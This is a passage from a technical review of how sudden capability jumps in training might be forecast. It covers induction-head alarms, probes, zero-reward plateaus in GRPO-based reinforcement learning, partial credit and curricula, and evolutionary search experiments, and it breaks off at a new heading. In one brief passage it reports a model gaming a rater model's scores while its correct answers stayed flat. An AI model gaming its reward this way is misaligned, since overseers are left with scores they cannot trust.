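An engineer could not infer from a score of 0.93 how unreliable the alarms were. Wang and colleagues had chosen the middle rule in advance, and six of its ten alarms were false. Its median lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. When they applied the same rule to runs with other seeds, it detected none of the runs that grokked.

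Researchers may also not know which ability to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method that groups examples whose losses change in similar ways during training. It can find groups that improve abruptly even when the overall loss changes smoothly, and nobody has to name the skill beforehand. Because the method relies on changes in loss that have already happened, it is better suited to discovering which abilities appear suddenly than to forecasting them.

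### Forecasting when each run will jump

*Developmental interpretability* studies how mechanisms form and change during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts it with work that analyzes only the finished network. One of the review's main examples is *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "A B" has already appeared and the network reads "A" again, it predicts "B".

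Induction needs at least two *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. A previous-token head records, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer can then find the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. Kendiukhov describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text just as its induction heads formed. The previous-token heads formed first.

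In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether this order could predict the jump in individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. An alarm predicted the jump when the score of a previous-token head in the first layer passed a fixed threshold. Howe counted the jump as having happened once repetition reduced the loss by at least 2, enough to multiply the typical probability of the right token by about seven.

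All 30 networks learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm preceded the jump in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the jump. The rank correlation between alarm and jump times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the runs jumped in the same order as their alarms.

Training loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, even with the advantage of a threshold Howe chose in hindsight as the best. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before the jump, and in at least one run 25 steps after it, so it was detecting a jump already in progress. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone, and reported that this plan was a mistake. The networks' slight early improvement at copying was not useful either, with a correlation of −0.03.

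To look for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe considers such runs essential for testing any alarm.

For the next tests, Howe fixed the rule before training new networks, including a forecast that each jump would come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. All ten jumps fell within that interval in the test with a wider network and less repetition, as did nine of ten in the test with a new version of the language. Each test also included three blocked runs, which produced no false alarms.

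### The altered language

The original false-alarm test was easier than it looked because the previous-token head did not form in networks that saw no repetition. Howe had expected it to form even there, but in that language the next token normally depended only on the current one, so without repetition, looking at the previous token did not help.

Howe therefore built a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one. Forming the head now improved every network's predictions, whether or not the network could learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. The head was still a necessary part of the mechanism, but its presence no longer showed that the other parts would form.

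Neither signal was reliable by itself, so a combined rule gave an alarm only when the previous-token head and a slight improvement at copying were present at the same time. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. Among ten runs that succeeded, it predicted the order of the jumps perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

The fixed interval also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the jump, with a median of 84%. A new rule, which forecast the jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, was right in all five runs of another blind test. However, the new interval is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans 1,250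 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule.

These experiments show why correlation, lead time and false alarms must be reported together. Training loss had an excellent correlation but almost no lead time. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, but it also goes off in every run that fails. There are no false alarms if the alarm never goes off, and it roughly never did when Wang and colleagues tried other seeds. The false-alarm rate also depends on which failures the researchers include, since the same previous-token head gave no false alarms in one language and ten out of ten in the other.

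Howe counted no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, using the combined rule where it was needed. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, even if future failures resemble these. All the blocked runs were designed to make learning induction impossible, while every ordinary run in the main experiment succeeded. The forecasts therefore predicted *when* a network would learn induction more directly than *whether* it would. They did not distinguish networks that would succeed from similar ones that would get stuck.

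Howe had less success with grokking in a collection of 466 earlier training runs. On arithmetic tasks, some networks had built the right internal structure but could not generalise. These showed more apparent progress than the successful networks before their jumps, and no forecasting method could keep false alarms to 5%. On another task, a method that needed no correct answers seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it gave false alarms in new tests, and it turned out to have mostly been detecting changes the researchers had made to the training. These results are a reason for caution about any general-purpose warning that nobody has tested on difficult failures.

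### Information that the network cannot yet use

Another approach is to look for the correct answers inside the network with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. For all but the largest network, Billa took the last copy saved before the network reached 50% accuracy and used probes to test whether the correct output could be read from its final layer.

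The probes did much better than the networks. On copying five tokens, a network with 7.4 million parameters got no complete answers right, while the probe identified 76% of individual tokens. On multiplication, the smallest network scored 44% and the probe 76%.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the network had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored on each token separately. If each of five tokens has an independent 76% chance of being right, all five will be right only 25% of the time. A probe can also learn part of the task on its own. Billa found that probes for comparing two numbers scored highly even on untrained networks with random parameters. Kendiukhov points out more generally that a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

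Billa also tracked a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many independent dimensions a network's internal activity uses. It fell sharply early in training and then recovered. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the fall always came before the network learned the task. But this order was to be expected, because the fall came in the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task, and these three were classed as hard because they took thousands of steps or more to learn. RankMe also did not predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first.

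All but two of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and network size reached 50% accuracy, and Billa had stopped training one of those two early. That leaves one clear failure, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Baherwani and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a missing piece, because they changed the network and observed the effect. In the Pythia models, whose learning times varied so much between seeds, they compared the first saved copy that could do a task with the copy just before it. They then ran the earlier copy with some of its attention heads using the later copy's attention patterns. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

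This worked for continuing a repeated sequence, completing a pattern and identifying who receives something in a sentence. The earlier copy already had most of what it needed for these tasks, but it failed mainly because it attended to the wrong tokens. No single head was responsible, and continuing the repeated sequence, for example, required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in a task built from many small parity problems. Each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden steps whose order and timing depended on the random seed. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads shifted from attending to all the inputs about equally to attending mostly to the right three. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right inputs from the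 start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

In a related task with long inputs, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but the same kind of help allowed them to learn at once. A network that lacks only one component can therefore still have a flat loss curve. This finding is hard to use for forecasting because the Pythia experiment borrowed patterns from a later copy of the same network, and the experiments on artificial tasks relied on knowing the correct pattern in advance. The Pythia experiment also went back by only one saved copy, so it gives little evidence of how much earlier the rest of the mechanism was ready.

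### What stands in the way of using this on large models

All the networks that Howe trained had one or two layers. In three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, the previous-token head also came before induction, and one model had the head but still lacked induction. These results only confirm the order. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the jump came between two consecutive saved copies, and each configuration had only one run, so there was no variation between seeds to forecast. Baherwani and colleagues compared seeds, but only in small models and on elementary tasks, and they leave open whether more sophisticated abilities form in the same way.

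A company training a large model would also have to choose an ability in advance and know which mechanism comes before it. Researchers know this for induction but, Howe notes, not for most of the capabilities that worry people. Probes similarly require someone to supply correct answers before training. The methods that need less knowledge have false-alarm rates that are either high or unmeasured.

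Blocked runs may be easier to obtain. Howe suggests removing the training data that a capability depends on, or using a design that cannot support it, and argues that this is possible in principle at any scale. A developer could do this with many small models and then apply the resulting rule to a single large one. Nobody has shown that the rule would still work at the larger size, and Howe's fixed interval depended on the learning rate.

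Larger models may also show less warning before their performance improves. Billa found no detectable warning on tasks that were easy for a network, because the internal changes and the improvement in performance happened together. Larger networks also learned the harder tasks sooner. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, there was no warning on seven ordinary benchmarks, but on a difficult logic task, RankMe fell and recovered about 49,000 steps before performance improved.

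## Reinforcement learning when no attempt earns a reward

When networks learned sparse parity, their weights moved towards the solution throughout the plateau because every batch of examples gave a slightly informative gradient. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, a model that never succeeds may not change at all, in which case there is no progress to measure, even inside the network.

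The standard example used to be *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves to reach a key before scoring any points. Systems that started with random moves almost never reached it. Recent research mostly concerns language models that solve mathematics or programming problems, and a program called a verifier checks each answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

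### How a group of attempts becomes an update

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of *G* attempts, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The method then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt, using a formula set out in *Structure Over Scale* (2026):

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + *ε*)

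The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is about 2.65 for the successful attempt and −0.38 for each failure. The update strongly reinforces the success and mildly discourages the failures.

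If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each advantage is (0 − 0) ÷ (0 + *ε*) = 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The operators see an average reward of zero, and the update carries no information about which attempt came closest to succeeding. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but this penalty contains no information about the task.

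If every attempt in every group fails, the model doesn't change, and its chance of success on the next attempt (the hazard rate) stays constant. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the expected training time then grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the initial chance of success per attempt. With a one-in-a-million chance and 768 attempts per training step, the first success takes about 1,300 steps on average.

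*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The book also notes that a flat reward is normal at the start of training, so the operators could not have known from the reward curve alone that they should stop.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) usually traces plateaus in a language model's training to one of three causes: problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible in the number of attempts allowed, or faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. Operators can tell the first two apart by counting the groups in which every attempt succeeds and those in which every attempt fails. But the number of groups that fail does not show whether the impossible problems will remain impossible.

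### Partial credit followed by a pass/fail reward

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether a model could learn a type of problem it had never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

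The model, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 of them in three ways, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | No progress |
| Share of test cases passed | Early improvement that levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
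| Share of test cases passed, then pass/fail | About 450 steps with under 1% of programs fully correct, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit works here because it gives failed programs different scores. Suppose seven of eight programs pass three of ten tests and the eighth passes four. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth program has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, the same values as if the eighth had solved the puzzle and the others had scored nothing. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever helped the eighth program pass one more test.

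That push can also fail to bring the model closer to a solution. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct, without looking for the sequence. This may be why the test score stopped being useful after 100 steps. Pass/fail rewards give no credit for such shortcuts, but they only work once the model sometimes succeeds.

Some programs may have worked during the 450-step plateau. With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 0.01% gives one correct program every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5% gives almost four in every step. Both rates look like zero on a graph from 0 to 100%, so plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale, or counting successes, might give some warning of the jump. But stopping at the end of the partial-credit stage would have looked sensible, since the score had levelled off and almost no programs worked. At the speed Sun and colleagues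 report, the plateau took about 32 hours on 16 high-end processors.

A rising partial score is not a reliable sign of coming success. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, much as it had on the first family, where the model went on to succeed. On the harder family, the model never produced a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with another puzzle family, with a 14-billion-parameter model, and with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their standard settings use a single seed, so these experiments do not show how much the plateau's length varies between otherwise identical runs.

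### Why other kinds of partial credit failed

A month later, Prakash and Buvanesh reported an apparently opposite result in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, leading out from a centre. The model had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. It never succeeded, and neither ordinary training nor any of three more elaborate methods helped.

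Two of these methods were supposed to reward individual reasoning steps. VinePPO has the model finish its solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and credits the step if the success rate goes up. Rewarding Progress is similar but uses a second model, called a prover, to finish the solutions. If none of the finished solutions is correct, the success rate is zero both before and after the step, so the step earns nothing. The third method encouraged varied attempts in the hope that one would succeed, but training became unstable and the model started repeating characters.

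All of these methods worked on a map with three branches of three points, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. On the hard map, Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-by-step methods for about five times as long as the others, but both still failed. They had to write their own versions of several methods and tested only one model on one kind of task, so other versions might do better.

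The two studies are compatible because their rewards measured different things. Sun and colleagues could run a failed program on test cases to measure how much of it worked. The step rewards that Prakash and Buvanesh tested estimated the chance of *complete* success, so they were zero whenever complete success was out of reach. *RLVP* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on file-handling tasks. Partial credit helped a lot when attempts in the same group earned different partial scores, but not when the scores were almost identical. In a task where the model never tried the crucial action, partial credit reduced the share of empty updates only from 100% to 76%.

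Different scores are necessary but not sufficient for learning. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard maps. These gave non-zero scores to about half or more of the steps, but the model still learned nothing useful. The researchers suspect that the provers' approach was too different from the model's.

A partial score can even rise without real progress. *VeriGate* (2026) describes training a model using a second model's ratings of its reasoning as the reward. The ratings rose rapidly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat, because the model had learned to produce reasoning that the second model rated highly. The ratings would therefore have been a misleading sign of future success.

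Another possible score, which *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses as a reward, is the probability that the model would give the right answer after its own reasoning. If this probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000, almost every attempt still fails, but the natural logarithm of the probability rises by about 9. The score can therefore distinguish between failed attempts, but someone has to know the correct answer beforehand, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

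Adding easier maps did work for Prakash and Buvanesh. When half the training maps had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard maps with an ordinary pass/fail reward. Maps with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. Maps with branches only two points long did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up the answer. In both cases the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped there, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds also worked, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which easier maps would help.

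### Can failed attempts show that a success is near?

Failed attempts might differ in their text even when the verifier gives them all the same score. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in failed attempts at mathematics problems. They recorded each problem's *time to first positive*, the number of training steps before at least one attempt succeeds, and compared failures on problems the model soon solved with failures on problems it did not.

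Their signal is the model's uncertainty about which token to write next. At each token, they estimated how many continuations the model was effectively choosing between, then divided the average over the first 20% of the attempt by the average over the whole attempt. A high ratio means the uncertainty is concentrated at the beginning, when the model is choosing an approach. Failed attempts at problems that the model later solved tended to have higher ratios.

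To test whether the signal also applied to whole batches, Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,024 problems and found the step with the most first successes. They restarted from that point with the same model, data order and settings, changing only the random sampling of attempts. This table compares two of these replays, with counts averaged over three runs. A problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds.

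| | Replay 1 | Replay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average early-uncertainty ratio | 0.924 | 0.812 |
| Training problems newly solved | 120 | 117.67 |
| Training problems no longer solved | 116 | 102.67 |
| Newly solved problems on Math-Beyond, a separate test | 12 of 134 | 8.33 of 134 |

Zhu and colleagues call the first replay the good one because it had the higher ratio and more newly solved problems. But out of more than a thousand training problems, it newly solved only 2.33 more than the second replay. It also lost more problems, so its net gain was 4, compared with about 15 for the second. The separate test favours the first replay more clearly, but a comparison of two replays is very little evidence.

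Many of the changes may also be due to chance. If the model has a constant 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 47% of the time. The problem would then often switch between solved and unsolved without the model improving. If many switches happened by chance, we would expect the numbers of problems gained and lost to be nearly equal, as they were in the first replay.

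Zhu and colleagues also tested a similar ratio on programming problems. They compared 83 cases in which an unsolved problem was solved at the next step with 550 in which it stayed unsolved. If we pick one case of each kind at random, the ratio is higher for the problem about to be solved 61% of the time (95% interval 53% to 68%), compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used the same data to choose how much of each attempt to count as "early", so the 61% may be too high.

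This is a weak predictor. If the ratios in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off for half of the problems that stay unsolved would go off for about 65% of those about to be solved. Only about 16% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 13% for warnings issued at random. The lead time in this test was one training step. Zhu and colleagues say that their summary statistics are not calibrated predictors of future success.

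The signal may be more useful for training than for forecasting. When every attempt in a group failed, Zhu and colleagues penalised the attempts with higher ratios more heavily, reasoning that the model can most easily change course where it is uncertain. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved 80% of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of three problems. It also did better than a model trained with equal penalties for all failures, which suggests that the ratio contains some information. With a Llama model, the method improved results on the 2024 competition but worsened them on the 2025 one.

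### When easier problems shorten the plateau

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why easier problems help and why some plateaus last so long. In its simplified task, a small transformer must carry out *L* instructions in order and gets a reward only if the final result is right. The transformer can already carry out any single instruction, so it only has to learn which one to use at each step.

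Let *Δ* be the probability of the correct result at a step minus the probability of an unrelated wrong result. Apart from lucky guesses, the chance of getting a whole problem of *L* steps right is approximately *Δ*ᴸ. The table shows this chance for three lengths, assuming the same *Δ* for each. In the full theory, longer problems have a lower *Δ* at first, because more instructions compete for attention.

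| *Δ* at each step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

On the longest problems, steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump. Testing only those problems shows almost no progress until *Δ* passes 0.9. Including shorter problems in the tests reveals progress much earlier.

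The learning signal from problems of length *L* is proportional to *Δ*ᴸ(1 − *Δ*). The first factor makes the signal tiny while the model almost always fails, and the second shrinks it once the model almost always succeeds. If the training problems increase gradually in length, the model starts to succeed on the next length while the current one still provides a strong signal. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*, since the model moves from easy to hard problems without anyone scheduling them. If the next length is much longer, the signal from the short problems fades before the longer ones provide any, and progress becomes very slow.

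The model still improves during this kind of plateau, because rare mistakes on the short problems continue to raise *Δ*. If *Δ* rises from 0.99 to 0.999, success on five-step problems increases only from 95% to 99.5%, which looks like the end of learning. But success on 500-step problems increases from under 1% to 61%. A forecaster could learn more from the falling error rate on easy problems than from the success rate on them, provided the hard problems are longer versions of the easy ones.

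The experiments mostly fit the theory. When Huang and colleagues trained the small network on a single length, it learned problems with 5 steps but made little progress with 15 or 45. When they trained it on all three lengths together, it progressed from each length to the next. When they used only 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training. The theory predicts an eventual jump, but this run was too short to show one, so its graph looks the same as that of a network that would never learn the longer problems.

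Language models learning to multiply behaved similarly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers got no answers right in 1,000 training steps. When the training problems covered a range of lengths with small gaps between them, the models learned one length after another. With larger gaps, accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only problems that differ in length, whereas real problems may also require different skills. For example, solving the two-branch maps taught the model a habit that failed on ten branches. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they replaced partial credit with easier puzzles, using two preparatory families of about the same difficulty. The model mastered the target puzzles after practising on the family that involved matching patterns, but its success rate stayed low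 after practising on the one that involved treating colours as digits of a number. Success on easier problems gives useful warning of success on harder ones only if both need the same skill, which can be difficult to know in advance.

### Discovering abilities or sharpening them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, testers can forecast its results by giving the model a very large number of attempts at each problem before reinforcement learning begins, because any problem the model never solves in those attempts will stay unsolved afterward.

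The main evidence for sharpening comes from pass@*k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that training often raises pass@1 without raising pass@*k* for large *k*, and sometimes lowers it. The trained model succeeds more often on the first attempt, but the untrained one can solve as many problems or more with enough attempts. In Zhu and colleagues' results, for example, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME problems from 9% to 28%, but pass@256 fell from 73% to 70%. On the 2025 problems, however, pass@256 rose from 40% to 47%.

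An overall figure can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. If the losses outnumber the gains, pass@256 falls even though the model can solve new problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise concludes that learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve while causing it to forget some easy ones.

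In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that discovery comes before sharpening. They trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics directly after pretraining and tracked pass@1 and pass@1024. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. They interpret the first phase as discovering new ways to reason and the second as sharpening.

The curves fit this interpretation but do not prove it. A problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts has a pass@1024 of only about 1%. If training raises the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to 64%, even though the model could already solve the problem on rare occasions. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and say that knowledge from pretraining sets a rigid upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

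*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from measurements inside models doing arithmetic. Training changed which answers the models produced but did not reshape how they represented reasoning errors.

The DELTA puzzles are stronger evidence for discovery, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving essentially all the puzzles in an unfamiliar programming language. Failing 128 times does not prove that a model's chance of success is zero, but a forecaster who relied on that test would have wrongly predicted that training would fail. The same forecast would have been right if training had used only a pass/fail reward. Whether an ability appears depends on the reward and the mixture of problems as well as on the model, so testing the untrained model is not enough to predict it.

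Forecasts made with access to the training run have not been much better so far. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the course of other models' training from the training records. The best predicted reward curves more accurately than conventional curve fitting, but still not well. On reinforcement learning, models trained specifically for this forecasting did worse than assuming the reward would stay at its current level. None of the methods reliably identified failing runs in advance.

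## Evolutionary and program search with and without partial credit

A language model learned the DELTA puzzles with partial credit after failing to learn them with a pass/fail reward. More than twenty years earlier, researchers made a similar comparison with evolving computer programs. They could trace every ancestor of a successful program, so they knew the score at each step before the success.

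### Rewards for simpler functions

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each population had room for 3,600 programs, which competed for the processing time they needed to reproduce. A program got more processing time if it performed any of nine logic functions on two 32-bit numbers. The simplest functions doubled its share, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two numbers have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ, and an output with even one wrong bit earned no extra time.

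The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. With no successes in 50 populations, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, far below the 46% seen when all nine were rewarded. No particular simpler function was essential, because EQU still evolved at least once when the reward for any one of them, or any pair, was removed.

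The number of simpler functions a program performed could have served as a progress measure in these populations. Just before EQU appeared, the parent program performed between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, with a median of seven. But these figures cover only the 23 populations that evolved EQU. If many of the 27 others also reached seven functions, the measure would have given many false alarms.

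In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program with EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. But in the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU relied on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Nearly all of the mechanism had evolved before any program performed EQU.

Fitness (the expected rate of reproduction) did not rise steadily. Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in this population, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step immediately before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the program that performed EQU, EQU disappeared.

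Harmful steps can be necessary because several functions share the same instructions, so a change that prepares an instruction for a new use may break an old one. In five of the 23 populations, fitness fell at the step just before EQU appeared, and in three of those EQU depended on that step. In 20 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, and only the large reward for EQU made up for the losses.

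Ranking programs by score would therefore have placed some of those closest to success far below their relatives. In the closely studied population, only two programs ever had the exact code that the harmful step produced, so neither the best score nor the average would have looked unusual.

### When a rising score leads away from the solution

A *deceptive objective* is a score that rises while the search moves away from the solution. A long rise of this kind is more misleading than a brief drop in the score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare a deceptive objective to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens when they push together.

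Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The ordinary score rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. *Novelty search* instead rewarded robots for finishing far from where others had finished, regardless of the goal. As a control, the researchers gave robots random scores. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| What the score rewarded | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
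|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

The harder maze had blind alleys that ended near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. For example, a robot that stopped in a blind alley 10 units from the goal would score higher than one that stopped 50 units away in the correct corridor, although the second robot would be closer to learning the route.

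A deceptive score is worse for an observer than no score. This one would lead an observer to confidently keep the wrong robot and drop the right one, whereas an observer with no score would know that the two can't be ranked. The observer couldn't foresee this error from the score's definition, since closeness to the goal worked in every run on the easier maze.

Novelty search suggests another way to measure progress, by how much of the maze the robots have explored. This is informative in a closed maze, where the robots eventually run out of new places to stop. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander off and keep finding new places indefinitely. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the ordinary score.

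Similarity to the finished product can be deceptive outside mazes too. In workshop slides, Stanley describes a picture of a skull that people bred on the website Picbreeder by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting. An evolutionary search that rewarded similarity to the skull produced poor results even after 30,000 generations, because the images that led to the skull did not look like skulls.

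The rewards for simpler logic functions avoided this problem because they did not measure similarity to EQU. An output with 31 of EQU's 32 bits right earned nothing, but a program that fully performed a simpler function earned a reward, and its instructions could later be reused to perform EQU. However, someone had to choose which functions to reward, and for an unfamiliar goal, perhaps nobody knows which components are useful.

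### Replaying evolution from saved states

Researchers can measure hidden progress by restarting the search from different points in its history, even if they don't know the components. In *Replaying evolution*, Blount (2017) traces the idea to a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked in 1989 whether the same living world would appear if evolution ran again from the distant past. Researchers can rerun evolution on a small scale by reviving frozen bacteria.

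In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They live on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so between generations 31,000 and 31,500, according to *e coli long term evolution experiment* (2020). *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that no other population had evolved it after 30 years.

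The ability to use citrate might have taken so long to appear because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or because it depended on earlier changes in that population. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in a 2008 study by reviving frozen bacteria from throughout the population's history and letting them evolve again. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that in all three replay experiments, citrate users evolved much more often from later generations than from earlier ones. If one rare mutation had been enough, the starting generation should not have mattered.

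The population had therefore moved closer to using citrate before any of its members could. This progress was not necessarily visible. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that two populations can have about the same fitness and the same visible traits, while only one carries the mutations that make a later ability possible. The replays did not identify what had changed, and ten years later Leon and colleagues still considered the full explanation unknown.

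Some biologists question how much the ability depended on the population's history (e.g. Minnich and Hovde, 2025, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*). Replays cannot completely settle this, because they measure the chance of success only under the experiment's conditions. A different food supply might change that chance, just as different rewards did for the self-copying programs.

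The method works for any search whose state can be saved, including neural network training. An experimenter restarts the search *n* times from one saved state, with different random numbers each time, and estimates the chance of success from that state as *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of successes. If this chance is higher from later states, the search has made progress, even if its score has stayed flat. A parallel replay experiment, as described in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018), runs many identical populations from the beginning, so it estimates the chance of success only from the starting point.

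When successes are rare, it takes a very large number of replays to detect a change in the probability of success. This table shows roughly how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that this probability has tripled, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Chance from the early state | Chance from the late state | Replays from each state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
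| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |

Each replay can cost as much as the whole remainder of the original run.

A more basic problem for forecasters is that a successful replay has already found the solution. Until a replay succeeds, early and late states both have zero successes. VinePPO had the same weakness on the hard maps, where it replayed a model's solutions from different steps and every replay failed. Replays can reveal hidden progress after a first success, and might help find a progress measure for later searches, but they cannot be used to predict that first success.

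### Letting a language model write the mutations

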